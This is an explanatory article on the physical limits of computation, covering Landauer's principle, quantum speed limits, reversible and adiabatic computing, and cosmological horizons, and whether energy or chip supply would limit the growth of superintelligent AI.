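# Does infinite computation need infinite energy, and would energy or information technology limit superintelligent growth?

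## How computation uses energy, and what "infinite computation" could mean

The physics of computation studies how much energy, time and memory a machine needs to process information. The field grew out of practical concern with the heat that computers give off. Writers on the future of artificial intelligence (AI) have since used it to ask how far superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at practically every intellectual task, could grow. One claim is that if intelligence can increase without bound, its limit is energy supply and not information processing. Sam Altman of OpenAI has made a commercial version of this claim, predicting that the cost of intelligence will fall towards the cost of energy. The essay *Energy requirements of the singularity* starts from a listener's question about how runaway technological progress would handle "infinite energy demands".

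The claim combines two questions. The first is whether unlimited computation needs unlimited energy, and in what kind of universe such computation would be possible. The second is whether AI growth would run short of energy before it ran short of the chips and other technology that turn energy into computation. The answers can differ, since a civilisation might run short of chips next year but not reach an absolute energy limit for a trillion years.

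When a computer erases information, it dissipates energy as waste heat that it cannot use again. This is the only energy that an electricity bill measures. The computer must also hold energy to run at a given speed, much as a swinging pendulum does, but it can keep this energy.

### Erasure and waste heat

Under Landauer's principle, which the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961, erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat. Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38×10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the minimum is about 2.9×10⁻²¹ joules. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, estimate that a modern transistor uses about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, some 35,000 times the minimum.

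Erasing a bit means resetting it so that nothing can recover its earlier value. This releases heat because the basic laws of motion never merge two different states of a complete system into one. A reset merges two logical states, since the bit ends up as 0 whether it began as 0 or 1, so the difference between them must pass into the untracked motion of molecules, which is heat. *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) derives the amount. Entropy measures how much information is needed to specify a system's exact microscopic state, and N random bits have an entropy of Nk ln 2. Clearing them removes that entropy from the memory. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy never falls, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. Surroundings in equilibrium at temperature T do so by absorbing heat equal to T times the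 entropy they gain, which is at least NkT ln 2.

Not every logical operation erases information. John von Neumann, who helped design the first electronic computers, supposed that every operation had to release a minimum amount of heat, but Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* why he was wrong. A NOT gate erases nothing, because it turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so the input can always be worked out from the output. An AND gate does lose information, because it gives 0 for three of its four possible inputs, and the 0 doesn't show which of them produced it. Bennett points out in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* that a program also loses information when two branches rejoin at the same instruction, because the record of which branch it took is gone, even if no line of the code deletes anything. Deleting one of two copies that are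 certain to be identical need not release any heat in principle, because the remaining copy is enough to undo the deletion. Reversible computation relies on this, and it has no minimum heat to release because the machine could undo every step.

Landauer's principle has had critics for decades, and *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) still lists their objections. The philosophers John Earman and John Norton argue that the principle is not independent of the second law, so it can't do much to defend that law. Bennett considers this the best objection, but it doesn't weaken the principle's minimum for energy use, because a minimum that follows from the second law is as well supported as the law itself.

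A more serious objection is that even an irreversible step could in principle happen without releasing heat. Bennett answers it by analysing a proposed gear mechanism that returns a sliding key to a neutral position from either left or right. When the two paths merge, the key suddenly has twice as much room to move, so its entropy rises irreversibly by k ln 2, as when a gas leaks into an empty chamber. The gear must then do work to push the key back into its original range. Other critics claim that every operation dissipates at least kT ln 2, whether or not it is reversible. Against them, Bennett cites explicit models of computers whose dissipation per step tends to zero as they run more slowly. A device that erases information at a finite speed also releases more than the minimum heat, and according to *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025), the exact limit can't be reached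 in practice.

### Speed and the energy a computer must hold

The bits in a computer are physical states, and a quantum system takes time to pass from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that this time depends on the system's energy:

Δt ≥ πħ/2E

Here E is the average energy measured from the ground state, the lowest energy the system can have, and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05×10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The proof starts from the fact that a quantum state is a sum of components with definite energies, each of which turns like a clock hand at a rate proportional to its energy. The system reaches a state fully distinguishable from its starting state when the hands, weighted by each component's share of the state, cancel out. Because cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x) for positive x, they cannot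 cancel before πħ/2E, however the energy is distributed among the components.

A system that flips back and forth between two states can reach this limit. A system that moves through a long sequence of different states takes twice as long per step, so a joule supports at most about 3×10³³ steps a second. Parallel processing does not raise this maximum. As Lloyd points out, dividing the same energy among a thousand gates makes each gate run a thousand times more slowly, so the total number of steps per second stays the same.

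None of this energy has to turn into heat. Lloyd describes a gate as borrowing energy from a store such as a battery, using it for the operation and then returning it. *On the Interpretation of Energy as the Rate of Quantum Computation* identifies a system's energy, dissipated or not, with the rate at which it computes. Dissipating a joule at 300 kelvin allows at most 3.5×10²⁰ erasures in total, while holding a joule allows up to 3×10³³ steps every second for as long as the machine keeps it. Over a time t the number of steps is at most 2Et/πħ. This bound grows without limit as t does, so the speed limit by itself gives no reason to think that infinitely many steps need infinite energy.

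The Margolus–Levitin theorem limits how fast a system can pass between fully distinguishable states, but a logic operation need not produce a fully distinguishable state. In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, Jordan (2017) designed a quantum machine that carries out any number of gates, G, while passing through only about three such states. Its record of completed gates is a broad wave instead of a sharp count, so each state overlaps heavily with the one before. The ratio of speed to energy then rises in proportion to G. But the machine's clock has at least one quantum bit for every gate, so the hardware grows with the length of the computation. Jordan concludes that deriving a speed limit from energy also requires limits on how densely a machine can pack information and how fast it can send signals. Known physics has limits of both kinds, and the Margolus–Levitin limit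 remains a reasonable guide for a machine of fixed size.

### Negentropy and memory

Erasing information uses up negentropy, which is how far a system is below its maximum entropy. In bits, it equals (S_max − S)/(k ln 2). Joules are a poor unit for this resource because a system can have plenty of energy and no negentropy. For example, a computer sealed in a tank of hot water, with everything at the same temperature, could not use the water's energy. An eight-bit memory known to be all 0s has eight bits of negentropy, which drops to zero if its contents are random. Two blocks of metal at different temperatures also have negentropy, and the heat flowing between them can drive an engine that erases bits until the temperatures are equal. Bennett and colleagues stress that one bit of negentropy erases one bit of information, whatever the temperature of the surroundings. The formula kT ln 2 converts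 that bit of negentropy to joules for the common case in which the computer releases its entropy as heat into surroundings at temperature T.

A long computation uses up negentropy even if its program erases nothing, because every physical machine makes occasional errors. Each error adds entropy, which the machine has to remove or store. Reilly and Lloyd estimate that this takes about ε log(1/ε) bits of negentropy per step, where ε is the error probability. With one error in a billion steps, that is one bit for roughly every 33 million steps. At any fixed error rate, infinitely many steps would therefore use up an infinite amount of negentropy. To avoid this, the machine's error rate would have to keep falling, and fast enough for the total to stay finite.

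Memory depends on energy held as well. The Bekenstein bound, which the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed in 1981, is the largest amount of information I that a sphere of radius R can hold if it contains total energy E, mass included:

I ≤ 2πER/(ħc ln 2) bits

where c is the speed of light. For a single hydrogen atom *Genesis* works this out as about four million bits, vastly more than any real device stores in an atom. Bekenstein, in *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, restricts the bound to complete, isolated objects whose own gravity is weak. It does not apply inside black holes, and Bekenstein does not vouch for it over large pieces of the universe.

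Most of the disagreement about the bound has been over the word "complete". The physicist Don Page imagined a ball divided by many conducting shells, with one photon that might be in any of the compartments. Adding shells increases the number of possible states but barely changes the photon's energy, so with enough shells the entropy seems to exceed the bound. Bekenstein replied that the shells can confine the photon only if they contain charged particles, whose mass adds far more to E than the extra compartments add to the entropy.

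In *The Bekenstein Bound*, Page (2018) finds counterexamples under many definitions of size, energy and entropy, but accepts a version of the bound that Horacio Casini proved. Under one of Page's own definitions, the violation he calculates appears only when 2πER/ħc is below about 0.0001, where the system holds a minute fraction of a bit. In *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, Hayden and Wang (2023) tested the bound on messages sent to an accelerating receiver. Ordinary bits and quantum bits obeyed it, but a quantum resource called zero-bits violated it unless the sender's space and energy were also limited. None of these exceptions would let a computer store unlimited ordinary bits in a fixed space with fixed energy.

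### Four meanings of "infinite computation"

People use "infinite computation" to mean at least four different things. The least demanding is infinitely many steps over infinite time. Reilly and Lloyd note that at any moment, a Turing machine, Alan Turing's 1936 mathematical model of a computer, has taken finitely many steps and used finite memory, but both can keep increasing. The steps can be arbitrarily slow. A machine that waits one year before its next step, then two years, then four, still takes infinitely many steps if it never breaks down. It needs enough negentropy for all the erasures it will ever make, and that total may be finite or infinite depending on the machine.

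Completing infinitely many steps in a finite time is much harder. Suppose the first step takes half a second, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on, so that the whole series ends after one second. On the usual reading of the Margolus–Levitin limit, the energy the computer holds must double at every step, growing without limit before the second is up. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) quotes the physicist David Deutsch on cosmological models that would allow this. They are finite in both space and time but have no limit on memory, computational steps or the effective energy supply.

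A machine can run for ever without passing through infinitely many distinct states. A three-bit counter that repeatedly counts from 0 to 7 visits only eight. Any machine with N bits of memory has at most 2ᴺ states, after which it must repeat itself. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, by the cosmologists Krauss and Starkman, raises this objection to a scheme that would, on certain assumptions, allow infinitely many computations on finite energy. With a finite supply of information, only finitely many of those computations would be different. A machine that never repeats itself needs memory that grows without limit, though the growth can be extremely slow, since 333 bits are enough to number 10¹⁰⁰ steps. The Bekenstein bound depends on energy multiplied by size, so it would allow a machine with a fixed amount of energy to keep adding states by spreading out, if there were room in the universe.

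Growth without a ceiling is the meaning of "infinite computation" closest to the claim about intelligence. Some measure of computing, such as steps per second, eventually passes any given level but is finite at every moment. Running forever at constant speed is not growth in this sense. If a machine's speed doubles every year, then once it reaches the Margolus–Levitin limit, the energy it holds must also double every year. Unlimited growth in speed therefore needs unlimited energy, even in a computer that erases nothing, whereas infinitely many steps over infinite time may not. Intelligence is not the same as steps per second, because a better algorithm gets more out of the same steps, and we can't work out from these formulas how far that can go.

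### Expansion, cooling and horizons

Whether a computer could have infinite time, room or energy depends on the universe around it. Ours is expanding, so galaxies that gravity does not bind together move apart. Cosmologists describe this with a scale factor, a, which doubles when those distances double. Expansion spreads matter out, so its average density falls as 1/a³. The energy density of radiation falls faster, as 1/a⁴, because expansion also stretches each wave. The cosmic background radiation, a glow left over from the hot early universe, cools as 1/a and is now at about 3 kelvin. Erasing a bit against a 3-kelvin sky takes a hundredth of the energy it takes at 300 kelvin, and a colder sky would reduce that energy further. But expansion also makes energy outside the bound clusters of galaxies ever harder to collect.

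Dark energy is the name for whatever makes the expansion of the universe speed up. The simplest candidate is a cosmological constant, meaning dark energy whose density never changes. Space then expands exponentially, and sufficiently distant regions recede too fast for light to cross the gap. Every observer therefore has a horizon, beyond which nothing that happens now can ever affect them. Krauss and Starkman put it at about 18 billion light years, and the region inside contains only finite energy. They find that without acceleration, the region in contact with an observer could eventually contain infinite energy, though whether the observer could collect it is a separate question.

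An accelerating universe also has a horizon temperature, which is the temperature of the faint thermal radiation that any observer in it sees. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculate it as 2.67×10⁻³⁰ kelvin for a cosmological constant, and expect the background radiation to cool below that level in about 1.4 trillion years. From then on, erasing a bit into the surroundings takes at least about 2.6×10⁻⁵³ joules. This minimum stops falling, so a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of erasures. If dark energy faded away instead, the minimum could fall towards zero. A universe that stopped expanding and collapsed would heat up.

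### Which input runs short first

Existing computers are so far from all these limits that the growth of AI over the next few decades depends on more ordinary constraints, such as the supply of chips or electricity. Economists use the term "binding constraint" for the input whose increase would raise output most at a given moment. For example, a data centre with 100 chips, each drawing 1 kilowatt, can run only 80 of them on an electricity supply of 80 kilowatts. Ten per cent more electricity would let it run 88, while ten per cent more chips would add nothing, so electricity is the binding constraint.

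Now suppose the operator replaces the chips with ones that do the same work on half a kilowatt each. All 100 can run on 50 kilowatts, leaving 30 unused. The number of chips now limits computation, even though the electricity supply hasn't changed. If the operator then buys another 100 chips, running them all would take 100 kilowatts, more than the 80 available, so electricity becomes the limit again. Whether energy limits AI can therefore change from year to year as operators buy more chips or more efficient ones.

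## Reversible computers that spend almost no energy

Ordinary programs constantly erase information, and Landauer thought no useful computer could avoid it. A machine could save everything it would otherwise erase, but its memory would fill up with records, and clearing them would release the heat that saving them had postponed. In *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, Bennett (1973) showed how to clear the records without erasing anything.

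### Running a program forwards and backwards

In Bennett's method, the computer first runs the program and records on a history tape whatever it would need to undo each step. It then copies the answer onto blank tape, which is reversible because the copy overwrites nothing. Finally, it runs the program backwards, using up the history records one at a time until the history tape is blank again. The backward run turns the original answer back into the input, but the copy remains.

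A program that halves a number three times, dropping any remainder, loses information at each step. For example, 44 and 45 both give 22, so the history tape has to record each remainder.

| Step | Working number | History tape | Output tape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 45 | blank | blank |
| Halve | 22 | 1 | blank |
| Halve | 11 | 1, 0 | blank |
| Halve | 5 | 1, 0, 1 | blank |
| Copy the answer | 5 | 1, 0, 1 | 5 |
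| Undo a halving | 11 | 1, 0 | 5 |
| Undo a halving | 22 | 1 | 5 |
| Undo a halving | 45 | blank | 5 |

To undo a halving, the machine doubles the number and adds the latest remainder. The remainder becomes the number's last binary digit and leaves blank tape behind, so no information disappears. The machine has to keep its input, 45, because every number from 40 to 47 gives the same answer. If the answer to a computation determines the input, and an ordinary program can compute the input from the answer, four more stages remove the input too.

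Bennett proved that if a Turing machine takes n steps and produces an answer l squares long, its reversible version takes 4n + 4l + 5 steps. A factor of two comes from splitting each step into two simpler ones, so the real slowdown is about twofold. The extra memory is a bigger problem than the extra time, because the history tape needs n + 1 squares.

Dividing the job into segments reduces the memory it needs. The machine clears its history after each segment and keeps only a snapshot of its working memory. For example, a job of a million steps that uses 100 squares of working memory would need a million squares of history in a single run. In 100 segments, it needs 10,000 squares for the history of one segment and another 10,000 for the snapshots. Removing the snapshots takes a second pass, so the machine performs every original step twice forwards and twice backwards. For a job of n steps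 that uses s squares of working memory, the best choice of segments needs about 2√(ns) squares of temporary storage. Bennett hoped that nesting segments inside one another could make this storage grow only as log n, with the time growing perhaps as n². Some programs can run reversibly with no extra time or storage. Bennett (1982), in *The Thermodynamics of Computation*, gives the example of numerically integrating differential equations.

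### Why slow operations dissipate less

Reversible logic removes the minimum heat of erasure, but the machine still loses energy to friction. The drag on a part moving slowly through a fluid is proportional to its speed. Moving the part a distance d in time t requires a speed of d/t, so the energy lost, which is force times distance, is proportional to d²/t. Taking twice as long halves the loss. The same is true of electrical resistance. If a charge q flows steadily through a resistance R for a time t, the current is q/t and the energy lost as heat is q²R/t.

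Bennett's favourite example of a slow, efficient machine is RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA one unit at a time. In bacteria it adds about 30 units a second and dissipates about 20kT for each. The reaction can run backwards. If the chemicals that drive it were only 10% above their equilibrium concentrations, the enzyme would take 11 steps forward for every 10 back and dissipate only about 0.1kT per step of net progress. The backward steps do no harm, because later forward steps correctly redo the copying they undid.

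A program that discards information can't run like this. If it moved backwards, it would reach states with several possible predecessors and drift into states it had never been in. Preventing this takes about kT ln 2 of energy per discarded bit to push the machine forwards, which is Landauer's minimum.

Now suppose that a reversible operation lasting t seconds dissipates c/t, where c is the energy that a one-second operation would dissipate. Let the first operation take one second, the second four, the third nine and operation k take k² seconds. The total energy dissipated is then

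c(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) = cπ²/6 ≈ 1.64c

Infinitely many operations therefore dissipate a finite amount of energy, and the first ten account for 1.55c of it. But the machine becomes extremely slow, taking about 10.6 years for its first thousand operations and 10.6 billion years for its first million. A schedule in which operation k takes k^1.1 seconds dissipates about 11c in total and reaches the millionth operation in 60,000 years. If operation k takes only k seconds, the total energy is infinite, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

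### The cost of correcting errors

This sum leaves out errors. Correcting an error gives the machine a random record of what went wrong. Running the program backwards can't remove that record, because the program didn't produce it, so the machine has to erase it.

Each step can use very little energy. With one error per billion steps at 300 kelvin, Reilly and Lloyd's estimate is about 86 joules for 10³⁰ steps, roughly what a 10-watt light bulb uses in nine seconds. But if the error rate and temperature both stay fixed, the total energy grows without limit as the number of steps increases.

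Slowing the machine down can make this worse, as Bennett and colleagues argued in their dispute with Sandberg and colleagues over whether a civilisation should wait for a colder universe. If errors occur at a constant rate per second, a slower operation leaves more time for them. Suppose an operation that takes time t loses energy a/t to friction and bt to errors. The total loss is lowest when t = √(a/b), where it equals 2√(ab). In the schedule above, the friction loss of operation k falls as 1/k² while its error loss rises as k².

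Molecular machines have a similar problem. Bennett's copying enzyme makes errors in proportion to its total number of steps, forward and backward, and a weakly driven enzyme takes many more steps for each unit it adds. If its intrinsic error rate is one in 10,000, driving it at 0.1kT per step raises the rate to about one in 1,000. At 0.0001kT or less, the copy would be almost entirely wrong.

The total could still be finite if the error rate kept falling. Bennett sees no thermodynamic limit to how rare errors can be made. Designers could cool the machine, enlarge the parts that distinguish correct results from errors, or make the machine heavier to suppress quantum tunnelling. A thermal error has to cross an energy barrier, and its probability falls exponentially with the barrier's height. In the k² schedule, the total would be finite if the error rate per second fell as 1/k⁴. The barrier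 would then have to rise by 4k_BT ln k, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, or about 276k_BT by operation 10³⁰. Bennett puts the strength of a covalent chemical bond at around 100k_BT.

However, the barrier would have to keep rising forever, and it protects only against thermal errors. A single radioactive decay can release a million electronvolts, about 40 million kT at room temperature. A falling temperature would also reduce the heat released by each erasure.

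### Why a finite memory repeats itself

Even a machine that never made an error would run out of new states, because N bits of memory allow only 2ᴺ of them. An irreversible machine may then settle into a loop that leaves out its early states. For example, it could count up to 7 and then alternate between 6 and 7 for ever. A reversible machine can't do this, because each of its states can have only one predecessor, and 6 would have two, 5 and 7. The first state it revisits must be its starting state, and it then repeats the whole computation. With 100 bits, this happens within 1.3×10³⁰ steps. Infinitely many operations for 1.64c would therefore be a finite computation repeated for ever.

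Adding memory avoids the repetition, but Bennett's method needs blank memory, and clearing memory uses up negentropy. Sandberg and colleagues, in a passage that Bennett and colleagues quote, list creating new memory among the operations that have to be irreversible. A machine that only counts needs very little memory, and clearing enough to number 10¹⁰⁰ steps takes less than 10⁻¹⁸ joules at 300 kelvin. The energy needed still grows without limit, though slowly, and a machine that stores the answers to new problems would fill its memory much faster.

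### Universes in which computation would be free

*Conservative Logic* (Fredkin and Toffoli, 1982) describes a model of computing in which unlimited computation would use no energy, provided the world had no friction or noise. In its best-known form, hard billiard balls enter a box of fixed mirrors at exactly equal speeds. A ball stands for 1 and a missing ball for 0.

The computer performs logic where two paths cross. If only one ball arrives, it goes straight on. If both arrive, they bounce off each other and leave along two different paths. A ball on either of those paths means "x and y", while a ball that went straight on means "x and not y" or "y and not x". With mirrors to steer the balls, enough crossings can compute any logical function. Bennett gives the example of a box that tests whether a five-bit number is prime. The balls lose no energy in collisions, so the computer runs at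 full speed and dissipates nothing.

In our universe, a billiard-ball computer would fail almost at once. Because the balls are round, each collision roughly doubles any error in their aim. Quantum uncertainty alone gives a real billiard ball an error of about one part in 10¹⁵, which would make its path unpredictable after a few dozen collisions. Bennett calculates that even with perfect balls and perfect aim, the changing gravitational pull of turbulent gas in nearby stars would randomise the motion within a few hundred collisions. Correcting the paths every few collisions would make the computer dissipate energy again. Square balls that never rotated would avoid the doubling, but Bennett notes that square atoms don't exist in nature.

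Reversible cellular automata have no small errors to amplify, because each cell is always in one of a fixed set of states. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change together under a fixed rule, and it is reversible if every pattern has exactly one predecessor. Norman Margolus, of the Margolus-Levitin speed limit, published an example in 1984 in which each cell is either full or empty. Its rule divides the grid into blocks of two cells by two. If a block has one full cell, the contents move to the opposite corner. If it has two full cells on a diagonal, they switch to the other diagonal. Other blocks stay the same. The block boundaries then shift one cell across and one cell down, and the rule applies again. Single full cells travel diagonally and collide like billiard balls, so the grid can reproduce Fredkin and Toffoli's computer.

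On an infinite grid with enough empty space, such a computer could run forever without using up any resources. Erasing a bit would still require space, because the rule never merges two patterns, so the bit would have to move into other cells. In John Conway's Game of Life, another cellular automaton, many patterns have the same successor. A lone full cell, for instance, vanishes, so a computer could erase bits without having to put them anywhere. Our universe has no rule that merges patterns this way, and thermal noise keeps producing errors that need erasing.

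### Laboratory tests of Landauer's principle

For half a century, Landauer's principle remained a subject for thought experiments because nobody could measure such small amounts of heat. In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues measured it using a microscopic bead in a liquid. They used a laser to create two energy wells, one for 0 and one for 1. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the wells, pushed the bead towards one side and raised the barrier again. They calculated the heat from the bead's recorded path and the changing shape of the wells. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* explains that the average heat approached kT ln 2 as the erasure became slower.

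Later experiments show how much a faster erasure costs. Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, used a cantilever, a tiny springboard that vibrates about 1,090 times a second in air. An electrode pulled on it, and a feedback circuit switched the voltage each time the tip crossed the midpoint, so the tip moved as if it had two wells. For slow erasures, the average work was close to

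W = kT(ln 2 + 4.2/m)

where m is the length of the erasure in vibration periods. An erasure lasting ten periods takes about 1.11kT, and one lasting a hundred takes 0.74kT. The slowest erasures matched kT ln 2 to within an uncertainty of 1%. The second term is the same 1/t loss that a reversible operation has, here added to the cost of erasure.

Erasures shorter than about two periods followed a different pattern, because the cantilever had no time to pass its heat to the air. Barros and colleagues trained a neural network to find better ways of moving the wells. For an erasure lasting a single period, the network's method needed a quarter of the work that the simple method did.

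Two kinds of experiment seem to use less energy than the limit allows. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* describes one in which the wells had different sizes. Resetting the bit to the larger well gives the particle more room, which increases its entropy and reduces the energy needed. Dago and Bellon (2026), in *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath*, erased a bit using only 78% of kT ln 2. They also used a cantilever with a feedback circuit, but made the circuit switch wells slightly late, after the tip had passed the midpoint. Each late switch took energy out of the cantilever and cooled it below the temperature of the surrounding air.

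Dago and Bellon don't regard this as a violation. To switch late, the circuit must store which well the tip came from, and that information accounts for the missing energy. In the extreme case they consider, the delay is so long that the tip never leaves its original well during the first half of the erasure. The measured work would then be zero, but clearing the circuit's record would take exactly kT ln 2 of energy.

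These memories are laboratory instruments, and none would be practical in a computer. Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, studied something closer to a usable device: a vortex, or tiny magnetic whirlpool, in a niobium film at 4.2 kelvin. An alternating current pushed the vortex back and forth between two resting positions a few nanometres apart. At best, each cycle took four times the Landauer limit at that temperature, or about 1.6×10⁻²² joules. The cycle did not erase the bit, but simulations put the work for an erasure within ten times the limit.

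Operating a chip at 4.2 kelvin doesn't reduce the total energy needed to erase a bit below the room-temperature limit if the heat ends up in a warm room. An ideal refrigerator moving heat from 4.2 to 300 kelvin delivers about 71 times as much heat to the room as it takes from the chip, which brings the minimum for each erased bit back to 2.9×10⁻²¹ joules.

### Energy-recovering chips

A conventional chip loses far more energy than the Landauer limit each time it switches. It charges a wire to a voltage V and later dumps the charge, and each switch turns about ½CV² into heat, where C is the wire's capacitance. An adiabatic chip raises the voltage gradually and then draws the charge back into the power supply for reuse. *RENESIS (2026)*, which presents software for designing such chips, explains that they need reversible logic because the charge can return only through a conducting path, which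 exists only if the circuit un-computes its result. In real electronics, erasing a bit therefore turns the whole switching energy into heat, not just kT ln 2.

According to *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic (2026)*, the US government's JASON advisory group recommended reversible logic in 1984 as a way to save energy, and about a dozen research programmes have since made adiabatic test chips. These chips take in about as much power as conventional ones, but they return most of the energy to the power supply, which has to recycle it efficiently to achieve the saving.

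The London company Vaire Computing put the logic and the energy-recycling power supply on the same chip, called Ice River. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that in an August 2025 test the chip used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors of 1.41 for an adder circuit and 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors, at 500 megahertz. If the factor is a conventional circuit's energy use divided by Ice River's, 1.41 means a saving of 29%, which agrees with the first report.

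Ice River is a demonstration and does not yet compete with commercial chips. Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe (*vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50 of energy*) that the company had put most of its effort into the resonator that recycles energy and had kept the logic simple. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before. The engineer Aatmesh Shrivastava expects adoption to take a long time, because adiabatic circuits are slow. They produce less heat, so more of them can be packed together to make up for their slowness, but this raises the cost. *RENESIS* concludes that adiabatic circuits suit highly repetitive work that keeps the hardware busy. Much of AI is work of this kind, because it consists largely of multiplying matrices.

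### How far AI chips are from the Landauer limit

How far today's chips are from the Landauer limit depends on how many bits each operation is assumed to erase. Nvidia rates its B200 data-centre chip at about 1,000 watts and 2.25×10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second, or 4.4×10⁻¹³ joules per operation. If each operation erased one bit, that would be about 150 million times the limit at 300 kelvin. But an operation that turns two 16-bit numbers into one must lose at least 16 bits if it keeps nothing else, which brings the figure down to about 10 million times the limit. The circuit also loses information at its internal gates. Assuming roughly 1,000 gates that erase one bit each, the chip uses about 150,000 times the minimum energy.

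Conventional chips can't close all of that gap, because they dissipate the energy that separates a 0 from a 1. To limit thermal errors to one in 10²⁰ switches, this energy must be about 46kT, or 66 times the Landauer limit. If each operation takes 1,000 erasures, the B200 still uses more than 2,000 times that much energy per erasure, so chip designers could make very large savings before they needed reversible logic.

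## Machines that would finish infinitely many steps in a finite time

Reversible computers save energy by running slowly. A computer that completed infinitely many steps in a finite time would have to keep speeding up, and the faster it ran, the more energy it would have to hold. Physicists have proposed two ways around this, using either a collapsing universe that supplies unlimited energy or a black hole from which someone could watch an entire endless computation.

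### A one-kilogram computer

Lloyd calculated how fast a computer could run if it used all the energy in one kilogram of matter. A kilogram contains 9.0×10¹⁶ joules by E = mc², and the Margolus–Levitin limit allows at most 5.4×10⁵⁰ operations a second with that much energy. Ordinary computers are far slower because nearly all their energy is in the mass of their particles, where it does no computing, and because they use a huge number of electrons to store each bit.

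To estimate the memory, Lloyd imagined turning the whole kilogram into radiation inside a one-litre box. The radiation, which he compares to a thermonuclear explosion, would have a temperature of 590 million kelvin, and its exact state could store 2.1×10³¹ bits.

Splitting the work among more parts doesn't raise the total speed, because the parts have to share the same energy. If every bit had its own gate, each gate would perform only 2.5×10¹⁹ operations a second. Light takes about ten billion times as long to cross the box as a bit takes to flip, so the divided computer would suit problems that its parts can work on almost independently. A calculation in which every step needs the previous answer would run faster on a smaller machine.

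Removing errors from such a computer would also be difficult. Lloyd calculates that even if only one in ten billion operations produced an error, the computer would have to take in and give out 4×10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. At that rate, it would use up its own mass-energy in less than a nanosecond. A kilogram of ordinary matter storing one bit on each atomic nucleus would be easier to control and could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

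### Halving the time of every step

The machine whose steps take half a second, a quarter, an eighth and so on would finish infinitely many of them in one second. Step k lasts 2⁻ᵏ seconds, so the machine must hold at least

E = πħ/2Δt ≈ 1.66×10⁻³⁴ × 2ᵏ joules.

The first step needs almost nothing, but the energy doubles every time.

| Step | Duration (seconds) | Energy held (joules) | What happens |
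|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.3×10⁻³⁴ | |
| 62 | 2.2×10⁻¹⁹ | 7.6×10⁻¹⁶ | Light can no longer cross an atom within one step |
| 143 | 9.0×10⁻⁴⁴ | 1.8×10⁹ | A machine small enough for light to cross in one step would be a black hole |
| 144 | 4.5×10⁻⁴⁴ | 3.7×10⁹ | The step is shorter than the Planck time |
| 169 | 1.3×10⁻⁵¹ | 1.2×10¹⁷ | The machine needs more than the mass-energy of a kilogram |
| 254 | 3.5×10⁻⁷⁷ | 4.8×10⁴² | Even a one-litre machine would be a black hole |

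The Planck time, 5.4×10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, is the scale at which gravity and quantum effects matter equally. Physicists have no established theory of what happens over shorter times, so they can't say what a shorter step would mean.

Gravity stops the machine at about the same point. Each step depends on the one before, so a signal has to cross the machine within a single step of duration Δt, and the machine's radius can't exceed cΔt/2. An object of energy E collapses into a black hole if its radius is less than 2GE/c⁴, where G is the gravitational constant. Halving the step's duration halves the machine's maximum radius but doubles the energy it needs, and so doubles the radius at which it would collapse. The two radii are equal when a step lasts about 1.4×10⁻⁴³ seconds, between steps 142 and 143.

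A larger machine could avoid collapse for longer if its parts didn't have to communicate at every step. A one-litre machine would reach step 253, but it would collapse at step 254, which would require the mass of about nine Earths. Even a much larger machine couldn't provide infinitely many operations in one second. Someone who waits a second can receive results only from within one light-second, and a region of that size becomes a black hole if it contains more than about 100,000 times the mass of the Sun. At the Margolus–Levitin rate, that mass could perform about 10⁸⁶ operations in the second.

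### Speed without energy

These figures assume that every step takes the machine to a state fully distinguishable from the previous one. Jordan's quantum computer doesn't meet this condition, and it can run any number of gates in roughly the time it takes to flip one bit.

The computer has a row of clock qubits (quantum bits), and the position of a single 1 in the row records how many gates the computer has applied. The position is a broad wave that moves along the row like a free particle, and the computer applies the gates as the wave moves forward. The timing of each gate is very uncertain, but the timings are correlated, so the gates can't get out of order. Jordan adds idle gates at both ends of the program so that the wave starts before the real work and finishes after it. In one example, with twice as many idle gates as real ones at each end, the computer gives the finished answer with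 a probability of at least 88%.

The machine needs stronger interactions between its qubits to do more work in a fixed time with a fixed amount of energy. In one of Jordan's designs, the strength must grow in proportion to the number of gates, and in another, to the square of that number. Infinitely many gates would need infinitely strong interactions and an infinitely long clock. A more compact clock could count a million gates with about 1,400 qubits, but each interaction would involve six qubits at once, and Jordan didn't find a way to arrange the qubits so that only neighbours interact. No one knows whether such a low-energy computer could also correct its errors.

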